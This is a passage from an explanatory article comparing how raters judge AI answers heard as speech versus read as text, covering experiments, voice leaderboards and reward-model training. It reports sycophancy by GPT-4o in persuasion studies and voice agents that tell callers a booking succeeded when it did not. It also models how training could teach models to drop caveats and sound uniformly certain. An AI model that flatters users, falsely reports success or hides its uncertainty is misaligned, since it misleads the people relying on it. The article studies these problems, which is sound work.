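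A voice conversation can also be pleasant without being more convincing. In *The AI's Poker Face* by Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), 616 people in Britain gave their opinion on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model argued that feminism had gone too far in one group and not far enough in another, and it had no assigned position in a third. A control group recorded their views aloud instead, which helped separate the model's influence from the effect of thinking about the topic.

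People's opinions moved towards whichever position the model argued for, and moved more when that position was pro-feminist. Even without an assigned position, the model shifted opinions in a pro-feminist direction. It also flattered people or avoided challenging them in nearly every conversation. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much they changed their minds.

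This suggests that liking a conversation is different from believing what the model claimed in it. If raters score the whole conversation, a flattering model might do better without having convinced anyone. But Frantzi and colleagues did not randomly vary the flattery, and they had few conversations without it for comparison. They identified it mainly by having another AI model read the transcripts, so the finding concerns what the model said and how it phrased it, not the warmth of its voice.

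The experiment had no text group, so it can't show whether speech made the arguments more or less persuasive. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that an AI could persuade people in both text and audio. However, the audio group had only 24 people, who could see a transcript while they talked.

Speech does seem to have changed people's opinions in *Language modality influences risk perception* by Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues. In that study, 984 people read or heard about the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies. Whether they read or listened affected how risky and beneficial they thought the technologies were. The technologies were unfamiliar, so participants may have had fewer fixed opinions than people discussing feminism or defence spending.

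### Conversational wording and tools for checking

In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people put more trust in a chatbot with a more conversational style, which came from its wording and not from speech. McVerry reports that the 477 participants believed they were helping to test a health assistant. Each submitted one sample question and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy for treating cancer.

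Conversational wording does not always influence people. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a text-based experiment in which an AI used evidence to argue against the unfounded beliefs of 955 people. Their confidence in these beliefs fell about equally whether or not the AI used a humanlike conversational tone. These participants read arguments against their existing beliefs, whereas Liao and Sundar's participants had asked a question and received an answer. People may examine an argument more closely when it contradicts them, and rely more on its style when they have no opinion.

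Liao and Sundar also tested whether people became more sceptical if they could check the answer. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could choose whether to press it, while the rest had to press it before continuing. A further group had no way to check.

Trust fell only among people who pressed the checking button. Nearly half pressed it when it was optional, but they may have been more doubtful to begin with, so comparing them with people who ignored it could exaggerate its effect. Making everyone press it removes this problem, although some will not read the result.

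Every answer in the experiment was wrong, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them find mistakes.

Answers that are only spoken are harder to check. IWM, the German institute where Franziska Gaiser and Utz ran their experiments, summarizes Gaiser's doctoral research in *Hearing is Believing* (2026). The summary reports that people rarely question what smart speakers tell them. Gaiser sees interactive checking tools as a possible remedy, but only if people use them instead of accepting the first answer they hear. Unlike the maker of a smart speaker, someone who designs a rating task can require raters to check a claim before scoring it.

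## How preferences change when raters hear answers instead of reading them

A good written answer can be tiresome to listen to, so raters could prefer a different answer when listening than when reading, even if they spotted errors equally well both ways. In two studies, people rated the same AI answers as text and as synthetic speech.

### Answers written for readers

Language models are trained mostly on ratings from people who read the answers, so they produce text suited to reading, with bullet points, brackets and long explanations. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) examined how people judge such answers when they hear them. They had GPT-4 answer 80 everyday prompts, such as why camels can survive for long without water, and converted the answers to speech. Three people scored each answer from 0 to 2 on six qualities, and every rater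 did both reading and listening tasks.

| Quality | Average when read | Average when heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Raters reliably gave answers lower scores for amount of information, length and ease of understanding when they heard them than when they read them. When raters marked an answer down for its length or amount of information, about nine times in ten they thought it was too long or gave too much information.

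Correctness scores hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that listeners judge accuracy as well as readers do. Almost every answer got full marks whether raters heard it or read it, so speech could not have raised the scores much. Probably too few answers were wrong to show whether listeners miss errors.

Cho and colleagues then collected preferences on 20,000 pairs of answers from people who could only listen, and trained two small open models on those preferences. They also gave the models written instructions drawn from radio journalism. With both the training and the instructions, listeners preferred the new answers to the original model's, or called a tie, in about three-quarters of comparisons. Brevity was only part of the reason, since one model's best version wrote slightly longer answers than the original (51 words against 45), but in simpler language.

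These changes in preference all concern wording, and many of them are reasonable. Brackets and long lists make an answer less useful to a listener, so a lower rating isn't necessarily a sign of presentation bias.

### One hundred pairs, read or heard

Cho and colleagues collected their preference pairs only from listeners, so they couldn't compare readers' and listeners' choices between the same two answers. In their 2025 review of preference learning in audio, Broukhim and colleagues found no research on whether raters favour longer spoken answers, as they often favour longer written ones. They also suspected that people who hear answers one after another might favour the most recent one.

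The 2026 experiment by Broukhim and colleagues used 100 prompts from PRISM, a public collection of conversations that 1,500 people had with 21 language models. Each prompt came with two model answers, and the researchers made sure that a quarter of the pairs differed greatly in length. They randomly assigned 94 US residents to read the answers (48 people) or hear them in one neutral female voice (46 people). Everyone read the prompt and any earlier conversation. Each person rated about 20 pairs, which gave roughly nine ratings per answer.

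Listeners were about as reliable as readers. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which here estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves rather than from raters' habits and chance. For a single rater, it was 0.33 for listening and 0.30 for reading. Averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.82 and 0.79, and averaging three would give about 0.60 and 0.56. The differences between listening and reading were small enough to be due to chance.

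Listeners took longer to reach this reliability, spending 136 seconds on each pair compared with 79 for readers, though both groups found the task about equally difficult. Reliable ratings could still be inaccurate, since raters who were all biased by the same soothing voice would agree with each other.

The paper also reports how often raters agreed when they simply picked one answer or a tie, and agreement was close to zero in both modes. But the researchers labelled the answers by the order in which each rater met them, and that order varied between raters. Two people who preferred the same answer could therefore count as disagreeing, so the figure is a poor measure of agreement.

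### Higher scores and smaller gaps

Listeners scored the answers 6.2 points higher than readers did on the 100-point scale. The words were the same and raters were randomly assigned to listen or read, so the difference probably comes from the listening task. Unlike readers, listeners had a second slider for sound quality, which may have changed how they scored the answers, for instance by giving them another place to register complaints.

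AI models acting as raters showed a similar increase when they received the answers as audio. Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores rose by about 8 points and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash's by about 13. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that AI ratings could stand in for human ones, since they correlated at roughly 0.7 with listeners' average scores, but replacing people with these models would not remove the increase.

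If hearing answers raises both scores in a pair equally, it doesn't change which answer raters choose, but it would mislead a developer who compared one model's scores from listeners with another model's scores from readers. The paper is inconsistent about whether listeners' or readers' scores are closer to those of the people who originally had the conversations. Its main text reports that listeners' scores were closest, while an appendix reports that readers' scores were closest and that listeners gave higher scores.

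Listeners also picked winners by smaller margins. When readers preferred one answer, their two scores differed by an average of 41.7 points (median 34), compared with 27.9 (median 20) for listeners. A developer who kept only pairs with a gap of at least 30 points, to avoid training on weak preferences, would keep more than half of the readers' choices but discard more than half of the listeners'.

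The gap may not always be smaller for listeners, and may depend on how the rest of the conversation is presented to them. In a follow-up on 30 prompts, new listeners heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers. When the user and the assistant had different voices, the average gap was 29.1 points, close to the 31.9 for readers of the same prompts and well above the 19.0 for the original listeners. When one voice spoke both parts, the gap was 16.5, but nearly half of those raters gave almost every answer a similar score and may not have been paying attention. Each version had only about 22 raters.

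### Length and order

Longer answers scored higher in both modes, but length mattered less to listeners. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with about 4.9 extra points from readers and 3.5 from listeners. Broukhim and colleagues suggest this is because readers can see at a glance that an answer is long, while listeners can't. This fits with what Cho and colleagues found, even though their listeners complained about length, since someone can find an answer too long and still think it is the better of the two.

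The difference between readers and listeners only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.045). When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with other voices, listeners gave longer answers 1.8 to 6.7 extra points, depending on the voice, while readers of the same prompts gave them 5.3. We also don't know how much of the preference for length is a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

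The second answer in each pair scored 2.6 points higher than the first. This difference is small compared with the usual gap between winners and losers, but it could decide a close contest. Listeners replayed the first answer after hearing the second about a quarter of the time.

The experiment found no sign that listeners favour the second answer more than readers do, although it could have missed a difference of two or three points. If memory fully explained the preference for the second answer, it should be stronger among listeners, because they rely on memory especially when they compare options, according to Bocconi University's *When Voice Guides Our Choice*, which describes consumer research with more than 4,000 participants. Readers also saw the answers one after the other, so the sequence itself may cause the preference. Varying the order between raters stops the sequence from favouring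 either answer on average, but it still affects each individual vote.

### Whether listening changed the winner

In a February 2026 paper, Broukhim and colleagues averaged readers' and listeners' scores separately for each answer to 100 prompts. The two groups gave the higher average to the same answer for 53 of the prompts, which the researchers described as agreement near chance. On its face, a developer who used readers' preferences to predict listeners' preferences would do little better than guessing.

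But readers would also disagree with other readers. If opinion on most pairs is almost evenly split and nine raters are too few to reliably show which answer is preferred, two groups doing the same task will often pick different winners. The 53% figure is evidence about the effect of listening only if two groups that both read or both listened would agree noticeably more often.

Anyone with the individual ratings can work out this baseline:

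1. For each prompt, split the listeners at random into two halves.
2. Average the scores for each answer within each half, and note which answer wins.
3. Count the share of prompts on which both halves have the same winner.
4. Repeat this with hundreds of random splits and average the results, then do the same for readers.

Broukhim and colleagues report this calculation for 30 of the prompts, using 400 random splits, in an appendix to the later version of their paper. On average, two halves of the readers agreed on the winner 54% of the time, and two halves of the listeners 56%. The ranges were wide, from 43% to 67% for readers and from 43% to 70% for listeners. Readers and listeners therefore agreed with each other about as often as two halves of the same group did.

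This comparison is a little unfair, because each half had only four or five raters, while the 53% came from full groups of about nine. Larger groups give steadier averages, so they would agree more often. If the true gaps between answers follow a bell curve centred on zero, a standard correction for group size raises the baselines to about 58% for readers and 61% for listeners. If listening changes nothing, readers and listeners should then agree on about 59% of prompts. The observed 53% is six points lower, but with 100 prompts its margin of error is about ten points either way, so it isn't good evidence that listening changes the winner.

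A fairer test would compare half of the readers with half of the listeners on all 100 prompts, so that every group was the same size. This test is possible because the researchers have released their data.

The winners are uncertain despite the reliable average scores because the reliability figure covers all 200 answers, so it includes differences between prompts, such as a question that both models answered well. Picking a winner depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, which is often small. In another appendix table, one rater's scores favoured the same answer as the full group on only about 60% of prompts in either mode, even though the group included that rater. For the fifth of prompts with the largest gaps between the two answers' scores, this rose to 76% for listeners and 78% for readers.

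Other results in the paper are better evidence that listening changed some preferences. For every rating of a pair, Broukhim and colleagues subtracted one answer's score from the other's. They found that the effect of listening on this difference varied from prompt to prompt by more than the noise in individual ratings would explain (*p* < 0.001). The effects had a standard deviation of about 13 points, which is enough to reverse the preference in many close pairs, but they went in both directions and nearly cancelled out over all the prompts. I would therefore keep the paper's broader conclusion, that readers' preferences may not suit spoken answers, but drop the coin-toss comparison.

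### Pairs that readers and listeners judged differently

The three largest disagreements suggest why the effect might differ in direction. In one of them, the prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish, and one answer gave three facts in some detail while the other gave a single fact. Readers preferred the three facts, 82 points to 48. Listeners preferred the single fact, 91 to 58, and one listener objected that the user had asked for only one fact.

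Another prompt asked for a six-month storyline for professional wrestling. One answer had a richer story, but it broke off after the champion was crowned at three months. Readers gave it 45 and the other answer 73, while listeners gave it 90 and the other answer 73. The researchers think listeners were less likely to notice that the plot didn't fill six months, because this is harder to check in 72 seconds of narration than on a page.

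In the third case, a user wanted something light to watch. One model made a reasonable recommendation and then invented more of the conversation. Readers, who could skip the extra text, rated the two answers almost equally, but listeners had to hear it and gave that answer 34 points and the other 75.

So listeners were harsher than readers about one real fault and more forgiving of another. But these are the most extreme of 100 cases, so some of the difference is probably luck and would shrink with new raters. The reasons raters wrote for their choices point in a similar direction, though. Listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often than readers did, and "detail" less often.

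The effect of listening looked smallest for factual questions and largest for open-ended and creative requests, but the type of prompt did not reliably predict the effect. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were factually correct, so the experiment can't show whether listeners were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also removed offensive and distressing material, and raters might respond quite differently to a calm voice giving dangerous advice.

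### Better sound and better scores

A rise of one standard deviation in listeners' scores for sound quality went with a rise of 7.8 points in their scores for the answer, more than twice the corresponding figure for length. Controlling for sound quality barely changed the effects of length and order.

Good sound may have raised the scores for the answers, or liking an answer may have raised the score for its sound. The text can also affect both scores. One listener complained of "glitch sounds" in the wrestling story that broke off, but the fault may have been in the writing. The software used the same voice throughout, and the researchers had replaced clips with audible flaws, so much of the remaining variation in sound scores may have come from the listeners or the text.

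In a further test, Broukhim and colleagues played the same answers in a voice called Serena, which listeners scored 18.5 points lower for sound than the original. If poor sound lowers content ratings, the answers should score lower for content in Serena's voice. But Serena also speaks more slowly and at a higher pitch, so this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of sound quality.

### Trying other voices

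To test whether listeners' smaller gaps occurred only with the original voice, the researchers tried three new voices, including Serena, on 30 of the prompts with 48 new listeners. They measured expressiveness by how much the pitch varied.

| Version | Pitch variation relative to the original voice | Words per minute | Average gap between scores when raters chose a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | | | 41.4 |
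| Original female voice | 1.00 | 158 | 29.3 |
| Serena, another female voice | 1.08 | 131 | 26.1 |
| Male voice from the original software | 1.47 | 144 | 28.1 |
| Chatterbox, the most expressive | 1.90 | 200 | 36.7 |

Serena and the male voice produced gaps much like the original voice's. Chatterbox's gap was wider and closer to the readers', but with only 16 listeners, it did not differ reliably from the gap for either the original voice or the text.

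Even a clear difference would not have shown that expressiveness was the cause. Chatterbox was also the fastest voice, by more than 40 words a minute, it came from different software, and its usual pitch shifted more from clip to clip. Listeners liked its sound about as much as the original's, so poor sound is an unlikely explanation, but the pace or the speaker could still explain a difference. The male voice gives some reason to doubt that expressiveness matters, because its pitch varied almost 50% more than the original's but its gap was almost the same. To isolate expressiveness, researchers would need to test several levels of it with the same speaker and pace.

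A wider gap also doesn't show that a lively delivery raises an answer's score. In each of these tests, a listener heard both answers in the same voice, so any advantage from the delivery went to both. Nobody saw a face. Users of public rankings do compare answers in different voices, but the words usually differ too.

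## What public rankings of voice models reward

Answers in public rankings of voice models differ in both voice and words, so the companies that run the rankings control how they pair answers, and some also adjust the scores afterwards.

### How Voice Showdown pairs answers

Scale launched Voice Showdown in March 2026 and takes its comparisons from conversations people are already having. Gosai and colleagues insert a comparison into fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, and skip prompts shorter than five seconds and fillers such as "okay". The user's current model and a rival then answer the same prompt. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in English, and nearly three-quarters of the prompts are small talk or open questions.

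Users would recognise the current model by its voice, so the platform gives it a different voice from the same model's catalogue. It also pairs voices of the same gender, because users may prefer male or female voices regardless of the answer. It delays the faster answer until the slower one is ready to start.

Disguising the user's current model seems to work. Gosai and colleagues estimated that coming from that model had almost no effect on an answer's chance of winning. The order of the answers mattered slightly more. The answer played first had an advantage of 0.05 in the Bradley-Terry formula, which would raise its chance of winning an even contest to about 51%. In the controlled comparison of heard and read answers, the small advantage went to the second answer instead.

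Users must hear at least three seconds of each answer before voting. At an ordinary speaking pace that is about eight words, which is enough to form an impression of a voice but rarely enough to judge an answer. However, Gosai and colleagues also show a transcript of each answer beside the audio. Votes count equally whether users hear a few words of each answer and then decide by reading, or listen to both in full and never look at the text.

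### How length and formatting change the scores

Voice Showdown reports scores on the Elo scale, a rescaled version of Bradley-Terry strength. A lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. Voice Showdown adjusts all the scores for order and for the user's current model. It also reports a second set that is further adjusted for differences in length and formatting, a method called style control.

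| Model | Score | Score adjusted for length and formatting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1,060 | 1,075 | +15 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1,059 | 1,102 | +43 |
| Grok Voice | 1,024 | 1,093 | +69 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1,000 | 1,000 | fixed |
| GPT Realtime | 962 | 1,015 | +53 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 973 | +53 |

Gosai and colleagues fix Qwen 3 Omni's score at 1,000 points, and only the gaps between models matter. When they adjust for answer length and formatting, every other model gains on Qwen, mostly because of length, which implies that Qwen's long answers had been winning it votes. Grok Voice gains the most, and its implied chance of beating Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio rises from 45% to about 53%.

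The published coefficient for formatting is 0.07 in the spoken ranking and 0.31 in Dictate, Scale's companion ranking, where people speak their prompts but read the answers. Nobody can hear a heading or bold type, so formatting probably matters in the spoken ranking because some voters read the transcript. Part of the preference for longer spoken answers may also come from reading, which makes that preference hard to interpret.

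Gosai and colleagues don't publish a coefficient for length. The adjustment comes from Scale's earlier ranking of written answers, where length had a large effect. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its rival, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

Adjusting scores for length can also remove credit for real quality, because a longer answer may be more complete. The adjusted scores help compare models as if their answers were equally long, but they are less useful to someone choosing an assistant, who will hear the answers at their actual length.

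### What the scores still include

Voice Showdown has no adjustment for warmth, expressiveness, accent, pace or sound quality. Matching the gender of the voices doesn't make them equally pleasant.

A model's voice can greatly affect how often it wins. For one model, which Scale doesn't name, the best voice won 30 percentage points more often than the worst, though both used the same underlying model, according to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown*. If the best voice won 65% of its contests and the worst 35%, against similar opponents, they would be about 215 Elo points apart, more than the 140 points between first and last place in the unadjusted ranking.

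That figure probably overstates the usual effect. Scale picked the best and worst voices after the voting, and with few votes per voice, luck alone would produce some gap. The two voices also answered different prompts, perhaps in different languages. But even a 15-point difference in win rate would equal about 105 Elo points.

A model's score combines the votes for all its voices. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by removing an unpopular voice, without improving its answers. Qwen 3 Omni might also score higher with better voices, since users who voted against it mostly complained about how it sounded.

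None of this is necessarily presentation bias, since users' only instruction is to pick the response they prefer. The app then switches them to the winning model for the rest of the conversation. VentureBeat presents this as a safeguard against careless votes, and it probably is one, but it also gives people a good reason to choose the voice they would rather listen to.

The adjustment for length may also remove the effects of other traits. If the models with the warmest voices also gave the longest answers, the formula might attribute to length some of the votes that warmth had won. Scale acknowledges this kind of problem in the report on its text ranking, where answers that took longer to load did better. Scale suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but also that some difference it didn't measure could be responsible.

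Many votes depend little on the voice. One user mentioned an interview with the company Quest Management and got information about risk management instead. GPT Realtime 1.5 answered about 20% of non-English prompts in English, and users blamed about half of its losses on mishearing. Among the most popular voices, losses tended to come from misunderstood prompts and incomplete answers, not from the quality of the speech.

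### Popular systems that fail at the task

Most Voice Showdown prompts have no single correct answer, so the ranking can't show whether people vote for wrong answers. A newer ranking, described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), has a partial check. Paid participants hold two live calls about the same scenario, each with a different anonymous system, and choose the call they preferred. In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the system has to do something, such as order a takeaway. In the other 20, it only has to give information, such as a pool's opening hours.

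When Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* launched in August 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was the most popular system, with an Elo score of 1,046. It completed 74.6% of its tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7%, the most of any system, but scored 908. Those scores imply that people would choose Gemini over Grok about 69% of the time, although Gemini failed nearly five times as often.

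The callers could not always tell that a system had failed. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* gives the example of a caller booking a dental check-up, who asks for Tuesday at 9:30, or the earliest free morning if that time has gone, and wants to hear the day and time read back. To make the booking, the system has to send a separate command to the clinic's software. If it tells the caller that the appointment is on Wednesday at nine but never sends the command, or sends it with the wrong day, the call sounds the same as a successful one. A real patient would find out at the clinic, but the participant votes straight after the calls.

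According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, AI judges, rather than the participants, decide whether a task succeeded. They exclude calls in which the participant strayed from the scenario, then check the transcript and the record of commands. To succeed, the system must have sent every required command with the right details and taken no final action that the caller didn't ask for.

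A failed booking that sounds successful is a serious problem for anyone who relies on preferences, but the tone of voice may not be the cause, because the words "you're booked for Wednesday" would mislead someone reading the transcript just as easily. A calm, fluent voice might make a caller less likely to question those words, but the ranking doesn't test this.

### How closely preference and success line up

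The contrast between Gemini and Grok is an extreme case. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* had both scores for 25 systems by mid-November 2026. In 199 of the 300 possible pairs of these systems (66%), the system with the higher preference score also completed more tasks. If the two scores were unrelated, this would happen in about half of the pairs.

The rank correlation, which compares the order of the systems on the two scores, is 0.42. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on 25 systems, several of which are versions of the same product. Its margin of error runs from close to zero to about 0.7. Leaving out two settings of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live raises the correlation to 0.68, but removing the two cases that fit worst is bound to raise it.

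| System | Preference score | Tasks completed | Seconds before it speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 1,089 | 74.6% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1,074 | 93.2% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 1,062 | 71.8% | 2.99 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1,059 | 94.8% | 0.81 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 990 | 87.1% | 0.57 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Mini | 981 | 60.3% | 0.62 |
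| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high thinking | 931 | 91.5% | 1.21 |

Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 are near the top in both preference and reliability, so developers can choose a system that is both popular and reliable. But a preference score is a poor substitute for testing reliability. The two Eleven Realtime systems are only nine points apart in preference, yet Mini failed about 40% of its tasks and Max about 13%.

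Part of the mismatch arises because Artificial Analysis's overall preference score covers all 35 scenarios, while the success rate covers only the 15 with a task to complete. A system that chats well about yoga classes but makes mistakes with bookings could earn a high preference score without any caller overlooking a failure. Artificial Analysis also calculates preference for the task scenarios alone, and comparing that score with the success rate would be fairer.

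### Whether the voice explains the gap

Artificial Analysis reviewed some of the calls and found that the popular systems tended to sound more natural, make fewer odd noises and respond quickly. These systems also differ in other ways, including how much they tell the caller, how well they understand the request and how politely they handle a problem, so we can't conclude that people were choosing the voice over the result.

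Speed also differs from a pleasant tone because it saves the caller time, which is a good reason to prefer a faster system. In August, Artificial Analysis found that preference generally rose as delays got shorter. By November the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.18 between speed and preference across the 25 systems. But Artificial Analysis measured delays on a separate set of reasoning questions, so these delays may not match what callers experienced.

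Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gives a cleaner comparison because it appears at two thinking levels. With high thinking, it took about three times as long to start speaking, but its preference score was only 27 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Speed alone therefore can't explain the model's popularity, which might be due to its voice or its wording.

Two of OpenAI's models rank differently depending on the task. In Voice Showdown, GPT Realtime 1.5 lost about three out of four direct comparisons with the older GPT Realtime. In the Speech Agent Arena, it leads with 1,000 points to the older model's 967. Voice Showdown users speak many languages, often in short prompts with background noise, and the newer model performed poorly under these conditions. Arena participants work through assigned scenarios. This difference in tasks is a more likely reason for the reversal than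 a change in how people felt about the voices.

Preferences can also diverge from measured ability when raters read the answers instead of hearing them. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) describes Talk Arena, a ranking in which 484 people spoke their questions to six systems, read the answers and cast 7,500 votes. GPT-4o did best on the benchmarks (standard tests with known answers), but people preferred a simple cascade that transcribed their speech and passed the text to a small Llama model.

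Li and colleagues then tested whether 20 speech benchmarks could predict the votes. Together, the benchmarks explained about 30% of the variation in people's preferences, and none correlated strongly with the ranking on its own. Most of the remaining variation depended on which models were compared, so people were responding to consistent differences between models that the benchmarks did not capture.

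Some of the differences that the benchmarks missed were probably in how the answers were written. In a sample of 100 user explanations, 31% mentioned the answer's level of detail and 24% its helpfulness, while 11% mentioned accuracy. The benchmarks also tested skills that users rarely needed, such as recognising a speaker's accent or age, since most users wanted an answer to an ordinary question.

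The 30% figure is rough because six systems are very few for judging 20 benchmarks. One of the two benchmarks that did predict preferences asked models to guess a speaker's age, and every model scored worse than random guessing. It is hard to see why doing better on that test would make a model's answers more popular. Still, Talk Arena's users never heard the models speak, so its results show that a gap between votes and test scores is not evidence of a bias towards pleasant voices.

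Artificial Analysis could take the existing pairs of calls in which one system completed the task and the other failed, and count how often participants preferred the one that failed. If this happened about half the time, participants were probably not noticing failures or not giving them much weight. To find out whether the voice was responsible, Artificial Analysis would also have to test the same system with different voices.

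### The same words in different voices

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) kept the words the same across voices in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. They took 120 short replies that actors had improvised while playing customer-service staff, and had six commercial text-to-speech systems, with eight voices each, read out the same replies. They made all the audio sound like a phone call, which reduced differences in quality.

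In the first study, 455 listeners heard a customer and then two versions of the reply, each from a different system. Half of the listeners chose the version that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the version they would rather talk to.

The systems ranked differently on the two questions. Voices from the company Rime had a 68% chance of beating an average system on sounding human, but a 49% chance on being someone to talk to. The corresponding figures were 33% and 49% for Google's voices, and 55% and 40% for Deepgram's. OpenAI's came last on both questions.

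In the second study, another 199 listeners compared the systems with the original actors. They chose the system 19% of the time when asked which sounded more human, but 36% of the time when asked which they would rather talk to. They preferred talking to the most popular system, from Cartesia, 49% of the time. People can evidently like talking to a voice without mistaking it for a person's, so ranking voices by how human they sound won't show which ones will win votes in a ranking like Voice Showdown.

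Girard and colleagues also found that, on both questions, voices from the same system varied about three-quarters as much as the systems did. The words were identical in their study, which makes Scale's 30-point gap between two voices of one model more believable. A test with only one voice per system therefore can't distinguish a good system from a lucky choice of voice.

Listeners preferred to talk to agents who spoke faster, paused less between clauses, varied their pitch more and let it fall further at the end. A brisk pace and falling pitch also make human speakers sound certain, so people may prefer voices that make an answer sound certain. However, the researchers did not ask whether the agent was right or seemed to know the answer. The replies came from human actors, and the links with pace and pitch are correlations.

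A voice's effect on votes is hard to adjust for. Developers often use software to predict how natural listeners will find a voice, and a ranking could in principle add that score to its formula, as Scale does with length. Girard and colleagues tried three of these programs, and none predicted which agent people would rather talk to. All three rated the human actors as less natural than every synthetic system, although listeners found the actors the most human.

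## How a rater's response to delivery could enter a trained model

Raters' votes can change how a model answers when a developer trains on them, whereas votes in a public ranking only change the model's rank. If raters chose an answer for its pleasant voice, training on their votes might make the model speak more pleasantly, word its answers differently, or both. The result depends on how strongly raters respond to delivery, whether the reward model receives the audio, and which part of the system the developer trains.

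### Adding delivery to the formula

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single strength. We can split that strength into q, the quality of the content, and s, the appeal of the delivery:

P(A beats B) = σ(Δq + λΔs)

Here Δq is A's lead in content, Δs is its lead in delivery, and λ (lambda) is the rater's sensitivity to delivery. Either lead can be negative. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the total lead into a probability, as in the original formula.

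Suppose A leads by 1.0 in content but trails by 1.3 in delivery, and λ is 1. The total is −0.3, so A has a 43% chance of winning even though its content is better. Raters who read the transcripts would choose A 73% of the time. If λ were 0.5, A would win 59% of the time, and it would win more than half the time for any λ below about 0.77. These numbers are illustrative, as are all those below that apply the formula.

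λ does not measure presentation bias alone, because it also includes any credit that raters reasonably give to a pleasant voice.

The formula also assumes that a good voice gives the same bonus to right and wrong answers. If speech makes errors harder to notice, as some of the smart-speaker experiments suggest, Δq itself shrinks, and knowing λ would not restore it.

### When the reward model receives only transcripts

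A developer can collect votes from listeners and then train the reward model on the text of the answers. The reward model has to fit votes that the voice influenced, using only the words.

If delivery is unrelated to wording, it only adds noise to the votes. Suppose A still leads by 1.0 in content, and delivery is equally likely to favour either answer by 1.3. A wins 91% of the time with the better delivery and 43% with the worse, so it wins 67% overall, compared with 73% on content alone. The reward model would learn a lead of about 0.7 instead of 1.0. It would still score A higher, but the developer would need roughly twice as many votes to be equally sure that A is better.

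Hiring more raters for the same two recordings would not help, because if B has the better voice, most of the new raters will choose B as well. The developer needs new recordings of the answers, or more prompts, so that the voice helps good answers about as often as bad ones.

Delivery does more harm when it varies with the wording. Text-to-speech software might read "I think it's Tuesday, but check the website" more hesitantly than "It's Tuesday". Suppose the caveat raises the content score by 0.3 because the model is unsure, but the hesitant tone lowers the delivery score by 0.8. With λ at 1, listeners rate the answer 0.5 lower overall. A reward model that receives only the transcript learns to take off 0.5 for the caveat, so training teaches the language model to leave caveats out.

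More votes would only reinforce this mistake in the reward model. The trained model would also leave caveats out of its written answers, which have no tone of voice, and replacing the voice later would not restore them.

Cho and colleagues used their listeners' votes in this way, training their models on the text of the answers without the audio. With this training and written instructions, one model used about three characters per answer that can't be spoken, such as brackets and asterisks, down from about nine.

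Listeners have good reason to dislike a bulleted list read aloud. But if the software misread the symbols, the voice may have caused part of the dislike, and a model trained on text has no information to separate the two causes. This does little harm here, because an answer meant for listening is better without asterisks anyway. It would matter more if the voice misread caveats or drug names, because the model might learn to leave out words the answer needs.

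### When the reward model receives audio

A reward model that receives the recordings can learn λ directly. If raters prefer a brisk reading of the same sentence, the brisk version gets a higher score. Such a model is also less likely to penalise caveats for a hesitant tone, because it receives the tone as well as the words. It still needs some examples of caveats in a confident voice to separate the effect of the caveats from that of the tone.

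However, the model in training can now earn a higher reward by improving either content or delivery. With λ at 1, a unit of delivery raises the reward as much as a unit of content, and delivery is often easier to improve. A speech-to-speech model can learn to sound warmer in every answer, but it can't learn a correct drug dose from the votes of people who don't know the dose. In a cascade, the language model can improve delivery only by choosing words that sound good in the voice it has.

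The pressure on content may ease with time. Once all of a model's answers have the delivery that raters like best, only better content can raise the reward further. This assumes that the reward for delivery levels off. If the reward model always scores a livelier voice higher, training could make the voice livelier than people like. Even if the pressure eases, the model may end up sounding equally sure of every answer, so listeners couldn't tell from its voice which ones to doubt.

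### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The loss in content quality is easiest to calculate when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model produces 16 answers to a question. Their content and delivery vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

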